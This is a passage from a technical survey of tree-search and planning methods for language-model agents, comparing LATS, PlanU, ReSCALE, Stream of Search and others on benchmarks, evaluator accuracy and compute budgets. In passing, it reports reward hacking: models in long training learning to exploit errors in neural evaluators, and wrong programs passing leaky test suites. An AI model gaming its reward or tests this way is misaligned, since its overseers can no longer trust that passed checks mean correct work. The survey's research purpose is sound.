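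Training also made TreeFlex return to an earlier state less often, in 12.2% of runs instead of 43.0%, while its success rate rose by 3.8 points. On a separate set of research questions, a smaller trained model reached 48.8% with TreeFlex and 41.5% with ReAct, but it generated about seven times as much text with TreeFlex.

Some agents do without rollback entirely. The method of Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, looks for objects in household simulations and carries out each action only once. A frozen language model writes general guesses about the home, such as "cabinets usually contain cups", and the program turns them into a probability for each place. It then chooses the place to check that should reduce its uncertainty most:

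$$IG(a)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat o}\left[H(b_t)-H(b_{t+1}\mid a,\hat o)\right]$$

Here $b_t$ is the current set of probabilities, $H$ is its entropy (a measure of uncertainty), and $\hat o$ is an observation the model imagines for action $a$. In the earlier household example, the apple has a probability of 0.6 of being in the fridge, 0.3 on the table and 0.1 on the counter. If a check shows only whether the apple is there, the expected gain is 0.97 bits for the fridge, 0.88 for the table and 0.47 for the counter, so the agent opens the fridge. The agent then uses the real observation to update the probabilities and the model's guesses about the rest of the home. For example, an empty sink can lead the model to drop its guess that mugs are often in the sink.

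Bae and colleagues report higher success on ALFWorld than other methods that don't change the model's weights, with two to five times fewer tokens. They also took an agent fine-tuned on expert runs and tested it in homes with familiar layouts but new object positions. In 84.5% of its searches, it visited rooms in much the same order as in training, so it had learned a route rather than how to search. Their method applies only while the agent is looking for something and its actions change nothing that matters. It doesn't help with actions that change the situation and can't be undone, such as sending the email to the client.

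### When the same action has different results

LATS stores one observation for each action it tries and reuses that observation whenever the search passes through the same node again. If a brief network fault stops a web page from loading, LATS will keep treating the click as a failure.

Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PlanU*, illustrate the problem using a choice between two stocks. The first always earns 0.9. The second earns 1 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing, so it earns 0.6 on average. RAP queries its world model for the outcome several times and keeps the most common answer, so it values the second stock at 1 and buys it.

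PlanU gives each action its own node, which can lead to several states, and stores a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average. It chooses actions using the mean of that distribution by default, plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. So in the stock example, the gain comes from keeping both outcomes in the tree, since an ordinary average over them would also give 0.6.

The team then gave every action in Blocksworld a 20% chance of doing nothing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta.

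| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | 45.9 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| RAP | 94.6 | 55.3 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| PlanU | 100 | 84.2 | 52.4 | 23.8 |

Two versions of RAP that used existing methods for handling uncertainty achieved much of the same gain, solving about 75% of four-step problems and 42% of six-step ones. With another small model, PlanU and RAP both solved 19.6% of the eight-step problems.

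The evidence comparing PlanU with LATS is more limited. On 45 travel-planning tasks with random delays, PlanU completed 37.8% and LATS 23.4%. On only ten WebShop requests with random network failures, PlanU succeeded on 50% and LATS on 30%. PlanU also makes undoing actions a bigger problem, because it has to repeat an action from the same state to find out how often it fails.

### Longer tasks

The LATS experiments on HotpotQA allowed at most six or seven steps. *ML-Tool-Bench* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) tested LATS on much longer tasks, taken from 15 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. The agent has 61 tools for work such as loading data, cleaning it and training models, and a complete solution takes 20 or more calls. Returning to an earlier state is easy because each node stores only the data its own tool call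 produced, and one branch can't damage another's.

LATS still did badly. The model's scores became inconsistent as messages and data built up in its context, and the search often chose failed branches over successful ones. With GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, LATS and ReAct both had a median leaderboard position at the 0th percentile. In a cost comparison, LATS cost 10.5 times as much as ReAct and did about equally badly.

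Chittepu and colleagues got better results by replacing the model's scores with checks written by people. In their best method, a program divides the work into stages such as loading, cleaning and modelling. It tests whether each stage is complete, for example by confirming that no values are missing, and gives the model only the tools for the current stage. With GPT-4o, the method's median position across competitions was 9.93 percentile points above LATS and 16.52 above ReAct. In a smaller test, removing the restriction on tools lowered the median position from about the 21st percentile to zero. Much of the gain therefore came from what the designers already knew about building predictive models.

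An agent that wrote Python code directly and revised it after errors, without tree search or special tools, outperformed all these planning methods.

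## How good the evaluator must be, and what search gains at equal cost

Tree search relies on scores for partial solutions. When Zhou and colleagues removed the model's scores from LATS, it did no better than repeated ReAct attempts. But the scores are often wrong, and these errors do more damage in tree search than in best-of-k, which uses the evaluator only once, to choose among complete answers. Tree search uses it at every step, and each choice limits what the search can still find.

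### How a wrong score spoils a search

If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 80% of the time and cannot recover from a wrong one, a single chain succeeds 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Best-of-k samples many complete answers and returns one that an evaluator approved. If the evaluator judges answers correctly 80% of the time, about 26% of all answers are right and approved, and 13% are wrong and approved, so the returned answer is right 66% of the time.

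A tree search applies the evaluator after each step and continues from one approved step, so its success depends on how well the evaluator judges partial solutions.

| Evaluator's accuracy on partial solutions (%) | Chance that an approved step is right (%) | Chance that all five are right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 97 | 87 |
| 80 | 94 | 74 |
| 74 | 92 | 66 |
| 60 | 86 | 46 |

When the evaluator is as accurate on partial solutions as on complete ones, tree search beats best-of-k 74% to 66%. At 60% accuracy on partial solutions, tree search falls 20 points behind. The evaluator still approves some complete answers at the end, but by then the search has discarded the correct branch.

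Sampling more candidates doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the program keeps the candidate with the highest score, and each wrong candidate has an independent 2% chance of scoring higher than every right one. The chance that at least one wrong candidate does so is 18% with 10 wrong candidates and 87% with 100.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, proved a more general version of this. Extra candidates make it more likely that the model proposes a right step, but they also give the evaluator more wrong steps to overrate. If the search has at least a probability $\delta_t$ of losing the last right branch at step $t$, then

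$$P(\text{the search fails})\ \ge\ 1-\prod_{t}(1-\delta_t)$$

A 5% risk at each of ten steps gives a failure rate of at least 40%. If the search keeps several states, it fails only when several wrong steps outscore every right one, which is less likely but still possible. The proof assumes the evaluator's random errors are independent. In practice, an evaluator that overrates one faulty derivation will probably overrate a rewording of it too.

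### Simulating evaluators of known accuracy

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate an evaluator has to be in practice by building evaluators whose accuracy they could control. One task was text-to-SQL, in which the model turns a question into a database query, with 400 questions from the Spider benchmark and 300 from a harder one, Bird. In the other, the model writes a short Python program to solve a GSM8K problem.

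CodeLlama-13B, an open code model from Meta, wrote all the programs. Three methods then used the evaluator's scores:

- Re-ranking samples five complete programs and returns the one with the highest score. This is best-of-k with a fallible evaluator.
- Iterative correction has the model revise its best program for up to ten rounds.
- Tree search builds the program one SQL clause or one line of Python at a time. It completes each candidate several times and gives the step the highest score that any completion receives.

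The simulated evaluator computed the correct score from the reference answer, then inverted it with a set probability. At 80% accuracy, for example, it inverted a fifth of the scores.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the evaluator's accuracy rose. Tree search did worse than re-ranking and iterative correction when accuracy was 80% or below, but it improved sharply at 90% and began to beat them. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower, mainly because it kept completing unfinished programs. Iterative correction was generally no better than re-ranking until the evaluator was perfect.

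Chen and colleagues next tested how well real language models work as evaluators. They showed each model a correct program and an incorrect one, and counted how often it gave the correct one the higher score.

| Evaluator | Spider (%) | Bird (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2 | 49.4 | 62.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0 | 64.3 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

CodeLlama's scores on Bird were no better than chance. In half of the errors the team examined, it had preferred a query that would not run. The team therefore ran every program, gave a score of zero to those that failed, and showed the evaluator the output of the rest. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 90.0% on Spider and 89.2% on Bird, a larger gain than switching to GPT-4-Turbo gave. On GSM8K, where a wrong program usually still runs, GPT-3.5 reached only 76.5%.

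The table below shows the percentage of problems solved with the best of these improved evaluators and with a perfect one.

| Task and evaluator | Re-ranking | Iterative correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, fine-tuned CodeLlama with program output | 70.3 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Spider, perfect | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| Bird, fine-tuned CodeLlama with program output | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.7 |
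| Bird, perfect | 27.0 | 32.7 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 with program output | 47.6 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, perfect | 64.1 | 66.0 | 73.0 |

No real evaluator gave tree search a statistically significant lead over re-ranking. Tree search's lead on GSM8K was measured on only 100 problems because the method was too slow to run on all 500. On Bird, with CodeLlama as the evaluator, tree search took 296 seconds per question and re-ranking took 17.

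Re-ranking got 28 Spider questions right that tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the evaluator scored a wrong program above a right one. In the other 11, the search stopped before it found a right program.

The 90% threshold has since become a rule of thumb, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists it as a requirement for Monte Carlo tree search. The figure comes from one fairly weak generator, two kinds of task and evaluators with random errors, so it will differ elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also left the most interesting case, GPT-4-Turbo, which passed 90% on GSM8K, out of the full comparison because it was too expensive.

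An evaluator can also have high accuracy yet be useless because it misses most wrong answers. In *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 judged answers as right or wrong. On GSM8K it was correct 93.7% of the time, but it flagged only 15.6% of the wrong answers. About 93% of the answers were right, so an evaluator that approved everything would have been almost as accurate. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 flagged only 2.9% of the wrong answers.

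### Trained evaluators

Developers can train an evaluator instead of prompting a general model to act as one. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while a value function predicts how likely a partial solution is to end in success. TS-LLM, a method from 2023, uses a value function to guide Monte Carlo tree search, much as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, does. The predicted value replaces the rollout, so the program can evaluate a partial solution without completing it.

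Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, followed this recipe on GSM8K and the Game of 24 with the 7-billion-weight Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, then sampled many solutions to each training problem and kept 51 different ones. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer was right and 0 if not. The value function, a copy of the model with an extra output, learned to predict this reward from the solution's earlier lines. Its weights store which partial solutions tend to work, so this knowledge carries over to the next puzzle, unlike the scores in Tree of Thoughts.

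On the Game of 24, AlphaZero-style search with this value function solved 74.4% of the games, using at most about 2,000 tokens per game. Best-of-32, which used the same function to choose among complete answers, solved 54.1% with 2,500 tokens. Search had a smaller lead on GSM8K, where it solved 56.0% of the problems and best-of-32 solved 53.4%.

Later systems often use search to train the evaluator as well. GroundedPRM, one of many listed in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), uses Monte Carlo tree search to label the steps of math solutions and trains a process reward model on these labels. That model then guides further searches.

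But a trained evaluator doesn't guarantee a gain. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared search methods on 23 sets of math problems. It used an open math model with 7 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen series and the process reward model released with it.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 chains | 71.4 |
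| Best of 8 chains, by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, four states kept | 71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Always extending the state with the highest score | 46.0 |
| At least one of 8 chains right | 79.8 |

Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as best-of-8 but generated considerably more tokens. The last row shows that the model often produced a right answer that the evaluator failed to pick. The evaluator's scores correlated with the correctness of the answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. They were also less reliable on kinds of problems that the evaluator had not been trained on. This may help explain why the value function for the Game of 24, which was trained only on that game, worked so much better.

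Joo and Klabjan accept that the evaluator will make mistakes and change how the program uses its scores. Similar partial solutions probably get similar errors, so keeping several versions of one idea is risky. Their method chooses which candidates to keep by maximizing

$$s^\top q-\tilde B\sqrt{q^\top K q}$$

Here $s$ contains the scores, $q$ marks the candidates to keep, $K$ records how similar each pair is, and $\tilde B$ reflects how large the evaluator's errors may be. Suppose the program keeps two candidates and $\tilde B$ is 0.5. Two near-copies that each score 0.9 have a total value of 1.8 − 0.5 × √4 = 0.8. Two unrelated candidates that score 0.9 and 0.7 have a total value of 1.6 − 0.5 × √2 = 0.89, so the program keeps the unrelated pair. This method improved on ordinary guided search by 17 to 35% on average, without any further training.

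### When a larger budget lowers accuracy

Ugadiarov and colleagues found that AlphaZero-style search got worse when they gave it more computation, in the form of more simulations and a wider, deeper tree. They traced this to the rule the program uses to choose its next step, and replaced that rule in a version called ReSCALE. The table shows average accuracy over several settings of each search.

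| Task and method | Small budget (%) | Medium budget (%) | Large budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game of 24, AlphaZero-style | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game of 24, ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

On GSM8K, the large budget is 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, and the small one is at most 2,000.

In the failed problems the team examined, the original search had spent most of its visits on a few steps. The program chooses the step with the most visits, so it can choose one that was favoured early over a better one that was rarely visited. A larger budget made the imbalance worse.

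ReSCALE makes two changes at the root of the tree. The first is in how it chooses candidate steps for the search. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each step's probability and keeps the steps with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing steps at random according to their probabilities, without drawing any step twice.

The second change, Sequential Halving, divides the budget. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the program works as follows:

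1. It runs one simulation for each of the eight candidates and drops the worse half.
2. It runs two for each of the remaining four and again drops half.
3. It runs four for each of the last two and picks the better one.

Each round uses eight simulations, so the program tests every candidate fairly before concentrating on the best. In a separate test on GSM8K, ReSCALE reached 60.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 4.7 points without Sequential Halving and by 1.7 without the Gumbel numbers.

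Both methods used the same evaluator, so its errors can't be the whole reason for the decline. The effects are modest, though. The drop on the Game of 24 is 1.4 points, close to the variation between settings. On GSM8K, ReSCALE gained 3.3 points using roughly ten times as many tokens.

Visit counts have another weakness when the branches are text, because two sentences may express the same idea, whereas two moves in Go are always different. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives the example of three solutions to an algebra problem, two of which make the same substitution in different words while the third uses another identity. Ordinary search counts them as three separate branches and may use much of its search effort on rewordings. The paper's method, LPC-MCTS, learns to give similar steps similar counts, and it did better than strong versions of Monte Carlo tree search on math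 and search tasks.

Fully merging similar branches can also go wrong. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tested such a method on math problems with budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. The method found candidate answers quickly but permanently discarded so many paths that it ran out of branches to explore, so a larger budget could not help.

### Exact checkers

Search is most useful where an ordinary program can check the result. A proof assistant, for example, checks each line of a formal proof against the rules of logic. Any proof it accepts is valid, however many failed attempts came before it. The only remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match what its author meant. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report gains of 10 to 40% over greedy decoding for Monte Carlo tree search in fields with reliable checks, such as math and programming, but only marginal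 gains on open-ended writing. Greedy decoding makes only one attempt, however, so best-of-k with the same checker would also achieve some of these gains.

Tree search has a clear advantage over best-of-k when the checker can also test single steps. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. On average, one chain in 1,024 is right, so sampling 100 chains, or 1,000 steps, gives at least one correct chain about 9% of the time. A program that checks each step and resamples the wrong ones before continuing needs about 20 steps on average to reach a correct solution.

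Few checkers are this informative. A proof assistant can reject an illegal step, which safely removes a branch. But a legal step may still lead nowhere, so the program needs another score to decide which legal steps to pursue. The same problem appeared in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, where iterative correction beat tree search on Bird even with a perfect evaluator. They examined 25 questions that only iterative correction got right. In 12 of them, tree search had chosen the wrong partial query from several with the same score, which can happen early on, when every candidate scores zero.

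Test suites are weaker checkers than proof assistants, because a wrong program can pass every test. Reflexion's self-written tests had this problem, and tests written by people have it too. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined reinforcement learning in which programs were rewarded for passing such tests. Of the rewarded programs, 8.8% failed a stricter set of tests. Close to half of these were wrong, and the rest failed for reasons such as faulty tests or timeouts. This means roughly 4% of the rewarded programs were wrong, which is a far lower error rate than that of most language-model evaluators, but a search that tries thousands of programs will have more chances to find a wrong one that passes.

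### The same budget for every method

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang et al.) compared several methods at equal budgets of up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question. On five sets of questions, self-consistency usually matched or beat the more complicated methods, including Reflexion.

The Game of 24 was an exception. With GPT-4, Tree of Thoughts stayed well ahead of self-consistency even at equal cost, because the simpler methods stopped improving early. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the rise in success rate from 4% to 74%. With GPT-3.5, however, Tree of Thoughts did much worse than self-consistency, and with GPT-4 its performance fell steeply when steps were scored at random.

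Tree of Thoughts was also expensive. At August 2023 prices, 100 games with GPT-4 as both generator and evaluator cost \$159.87 and gave 76% accuracy. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, the cost fell to \$33.53 and accuracy to 72%.

More recent results with trained evaluators are closer. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, allowed each method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. Their method, BG-MCTS, multiplies the exploration term of the search by the fraction of the budget that remains, so it explores widely at first and gradually shifts to finishing its best candidates. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the hardest problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on AIME, a US high-school competition.

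| Method | MATH500, 10,000 tokens (%) | 20,000 (%) | 30,000 (%) | AIME, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 3.3 |
| Repeated sampling | 39.3 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 4.8 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33.3 | 40.6 | 43.0 | 6.7 |
| BG-MCTS | 39.3 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 8.7 |

On MATH500, ordinary tree search did worse than repeated sampling at every budget. BG-MCTS beat repeated sampling by less than one percentage point on average and did worse at the largest budget. Its gain on AIME was larger, 8.7% instead of 4.8%, but that is only about two more of the 60 problems.

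The budget in this experiment covers only the text that the language model writes. A separate reward model with 7 billion weights scored every node, and its computation was free. This favours tree search, which evaluates many partial solutions, over repeated sampling, which evaluates only complete ones. Wei and colleagues propose a rough formula for reporting the total cost:

$$C_{\text{total}}\approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}}+2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}}+C_{\text{verify}}$$

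$P$ is the number of weights in a model, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and the last term covers checks such as running tests. If a model with 8 billion weights processes 20,000 tokens and an evaluator with 7 billion weights processes 60,000, the evaluator accounts for 72% of the computation, which a comparison that counted only the first model's tokens would miss.

### Search measured in training compute

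Another way to value a scaffold is to estimate how much larger a training run would produce the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the score of a model trained with computation $C$ and using the added technique, then estimate the computation $C'$ needed to train a model that gets the same score without the technique. The gain is $C'/C$, so if a model with a scaffold matches a plain model trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5.

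For LATS on HumanEval, they estimated a gain equivalent to more than ten times the training computation, because GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting, and they estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train. But LATS made each answer about 80 times as expensive. On HotpotQA they estimated a gain of about 400 times, which they describe as very uncertain because it rests on only two data points.

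There was too little data to calculate a gain for Tree of Thoughts. In the Game of 24, its search visited about 70 states and made four model calls for each, so it probably needed more than 100 times the computation of a single chain.

A simpler method, sampling 100 solutions and choosing one with a trained evaluator, had a gain of more than 26 on a math benchmark by the same measure. It used about 200 times as much compute per answer, plus a small one-time amount to train the evaluator.

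The compute-equivalent gain leaves out the cost of running the system, so a scaffold with a high gain may still be uneconomical. Training is paid for once, but search adds to the cost of every question, so a scaffold may be worthwhile for a few hard problems and wasteful for millions of easy ones. The gain also applies only to the benchmark on which it was measured, whereas a larger training run tends to improve a model at many tasks. The comparison for LATS gave GPT-4 only one attempt, so the gain over GPT-4 with 80 attempts would be smaller.

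### Equal budgets and reasoning models

Most of these comparisons used models that write short answers. Reasoning models are harder to test this way because a single chain of thought can use the whole budget. Miyamoto and colleagues included Qwen3-32B, an open model, but turned off its reasoning mode because it used too many tokens. Their results therefore don't show whether search helps a model that already reasons at length.

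*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) did include reasoning models. It set a limit of 7,168 tokens for ordinary models and 11,264 for most of the reasoning models, whose answers were longer. One version of Nvidia's Nemotron still ran out of tokens before finishing. This lowered its baseline score, so the alternative strategies seemed to help dramatically. Much of that apparent gain came from the token limit, and a longer single chain might have removed it without using more compute than the search.

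## Training a model to search without an outside program

In Tree of Thoughts, RAP and LATS, a program stores the tree and picks the branch to extend, while the model works on one piece at a time. Developers can instead train a model to write out the whole search, including dead ends and returns to earlier states. The weights then control the search, and they may also contain the rules of the environment, depending on what the training text included.

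### A search written as one string

Gandhi and colleagues tried this on Countdown, a relative of the Game of 24 in which the target changes from game to game. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, used four starting numbers and targets from 10 to 100. In one of their training texts, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44 and the target is 18:

1. The text lists five operations on the starting numbers and labels each result. For example, 74 − 44 leaves 24, 36 and 30, which gets the label 0,0.
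2. It moves to state 0,0 and lists five operations there. One of them, 36 − 24, leaves 30 and 12, which gets the label 0,0,0.
3. It visits the other four states from the first step and lists five operations for each. The solution uses none of these 20 operations.
4. It returns to state 0,0,0 by its label, computes 30 − 12 = 18 and notes that it has reached the goal.

A program returns to an earlier state by loading it from memory, while the text does so by naming the state and writing out its numbers again. Because the whole search is ordinary text, a model can learn from it through the usual next-token training.

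The team produced 500,000 such texts with 12 simple search programs that used breadth-first or depth-first search with rough rules for choosing what to try. Only 57% of the texts reach the target. The team then trained a small model with 250 million weights from scratch on these texts, and a second one on 500,000 correct solutions that included no searching. On new sets of numbers, the first model solved 51.27% of the problems and the second solved 25.73%.

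Part of that gap exists because the searching model gets more attempts. Gandhi and colleagues count a problem as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in the output, so a search can try dozens of combinations while the other model writes a single solution. But the searching model had no program to do the arithmetic or check the goal. It averaged about two arithmetic errors per search and solved slightly fewer problems than the programs that generated its training texts. It shared at most 57% of its visited states with any single program, so it was not simply copying one of them.

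Further training helped a little. The team collected 100,000 of the model's correct searches, fine-tuned it on them and repeated the process, which added about 5 points after three rounds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches added about 6. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems on which the original program had failed, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 programs could solve. A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), inserts steps from a known solution into the model's failed searches, so the new training text shows how each search could have recovered.

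### Chess with the search outside and inside

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of the two arrangements. The researchers trained a model with 2.7 billion weights only on text about chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex, including 3.1 billion chess positions. A training example could give a position and a move, followed by the new position, the legal moves, the chance of winning after each one, and the best move. Stockfish, a leading chess program, supplied the chess evaluations, usually after analyzing each position for one second.

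The model therefore learned the dynamics of the games as well as how to judge positions. It wrote the correct board after a move essentially every time on positions from chess puzzles, and 99.6% of the time on randomly generated positions that never occur in normal play. Almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 of its test games were in its training data, so it could not have relied on memorized boards.

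For external search, a program ran Monte Carlo tree search in the style of AlphaZero and called the model at most once per simulation. The model supplied the next position, the legal moves and their values, so the search needed no game engine. If an output broke the expected format, the program marked that node as worthless. This check couldn't catch a well-formatted board with a piece on the wrong square, so the search depended on the model's accuracy.

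| Simulations per move | Estimated chess rating (Elo) | Average time per search (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2923 | not given |
| 100 | 2988 | 40 |
| 250 | 3088 | 114 |
| 500 | 3131 | 187 |
| 1,000 | 3157 | 378 |
| 2,000 | 3209 | 729 |

From 100 simulations upwards, each doubling added about 50 rating points. The ratings are rough because Schultz and colleagues estimated them from games against Stockfish, whose own ratings come from fast games that a model needing twelve minutes per move could not play. Stockfish's strongest setting was rated 3474 with two seconds per move.

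For internal search, the team fine-tuned the same model on searches written out as text. Each text contains a tree of up to three levels, with two to five moves per position, and carries the values back to the first move. The prompt sets the depth and breadth, and the model writes the tree and its chosen move in one call. In one position, the model's initial estimates favoured a move to the square d6, but after writing out its top three moves one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

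In tests with up to four moves per position and two levels, the model became stronger as its written search grew longer. It wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The team ended these games as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. The internal ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those in the table.

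Both versions depended on a program that already played the games extremely well and could label billions of positions. Schultz and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that nobody yet knows how to build a good value function for general conversation.

### Marking dead ends, or rewarding complete answers

When a model writes its whole search as one string, the string gets long and its dead ends stay in the model's context. A Countdown search with five starting numbers can take 60,000 tokens. Kim, Doo and Seo (2026) reduce this clutter with tree-structured language modeling (*TSLM*), which trains the model to mark each step as open, dead or a solution. A small program reads the marks and copies each open branch into a separate context, which contains only the path to that branch and the alternatives listed before it. This outside program still sets the order in which to explore branches,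 but the model decides which ones are worth exploring.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on at most 10,000 examples per task. One task was to find the shortest path through a grid with obstacles, and the training grids were at most 10 × 10. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | Game of 24 | Grids up to 10 × 10 | Grids up to 20 × 20 | GSM8K |
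|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions only | 17.0 | 78.2 | 33.0 | 55.8 |
| Trained on whole searches as one string | 47.0 | 99.7 | 81.1 | 55.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on answers | 15.0 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 60.8 |
| TSLM | 100 | 100 | 91.5 | 61.6 |
| Tree of Thoughts, any of 100 end points right | 32.0 | 95.0 | 42.7 | 62.3 |

The model in the last row gets oracle feedback, but it was trained only on correct solutions, so it probably had little practice at recognizing dead ends. TSLM's large gains are in the Game of 24 and the grids, where an ordinary program can generate complete trees for training and could also solve the problems itself. On GSM8K, the team had to build the trees from a language model's samples and known solutions, and TSLM gained much less.

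*ToTRL* (2025) prompts Qwen3-8B to reason with a tree of thoughts and trains it with reinforcement learning, without example trees or a program that manages branches. The reward is 1 for a correctly formatted answer that lists every solution, and −1 otherwise. The 1,440 training puzzles are small Sudokus and sums in which letters stand for digits. Some of the letter sums have several solutions, up to four, and a model that stops at the first one gets −1.

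Training raised the score on small Sudokus from 66% to 80%. It also helped on tasks outside the training set, such as a version of the Game of 24 that asks for every solution (from 46.8% to 60.3%) and competition math (from 68.9% to 75.0%). On full-size Sudokus the score rose from 18% to 26%, a gain of only four puzzles out of 50.

The prompt alone did not produce these gains. Before training, asking the model to reason in a tree lowered its score on a set of logic puzzles from 95.0% to 70.0%. After training, it scored 98.6% with the tree prompt and 97.1% with an ordinary one. *ToTRL* acknowledges that its method only encourages tree-like reasoning, which may differ from an explicit search algorithm.

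### Reasoning models

Reasoning models get even less instruction in how to search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one, called R1-Zero, from a base model that had only been through pretraining. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs. A program rewards each output for a correct final answer and for following a simple format, and it ignores the reasoning in between. Each output's advantage compares its reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

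$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 outputs follow the format and 4 of the answers are right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

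During this training, accuracy on the AIME math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the outputs grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. In one output from the middle of training, the model squared both sides of an equation twice, reached a fourth-degree polynomial, then started again from the original equation. It had not been trained on examples of this behavior, and no outside program controlled when it went back.

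Reinforcement learning may have mostly strengthened habits the base model already had. DeepSeek found that some web pages in the base model's pretraining data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and says the data exposed the model to a large amount of reasoning. The model's use of "wait" rose sharply after step 8,000 of training, but DeepSeek also doubled the maximum output length at step 8,200, which probably contributed.

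DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search as well, early in the project, and gave it up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the two reasons in DeepSeek's report:

- The space of possible texts is far larger than that of chess games. A limit on the number of continuations per node makes the search manageable, but it can leave the model stuck on a branch that is only better than its neighbours.
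- The search needs a value model to score partial answers, and this was hard to train. Without a good one, the model could not improve by learning from its own searches.

Chess avoids both problems, because a position has a few dozen legal moves and Stockfish can label as many positions as needed. DeepSeek could only check whether final answers were correct. It also chose not to use neural networks to score answers on the reasoning tasks, because it had seen models learn to exploit the errors of such evaluators during long training.

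*DeepSearch* (2025) runs Monte Carlo tree search during reinforcement learning. Each step is 256 tokens long, and a path has at most about 64 steps. In tests of steps from 128 to 1,024 tokens, longer steps made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

An outside program can still help a reasoning model. A majority vote among several of R1-Zero's outputs raised its AIME accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

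### Is written reasoning a systematic search?

Depth-first search always finds a solution to a Game of 24 if there is one. In *How Far are LLMs from Real Search?*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran it on 100 hard games, and it examined 1,623 states per game on average. They then asked language models to search in their own output, using either a general request or detailed search instructions.

| Model | General request (% solved) | Detailed instructions (% solved) |
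|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning model) | 62 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model, 20 games) | 85 | 95 |

The two reasoning models did far better than GPT-4o. Lin and colleagues observed that these models did so by trying one candidate answer after another until one worked, which they judged inefficient. The detailed instructions helped every model, though the difference for DeepSeek-R1 was only two games.

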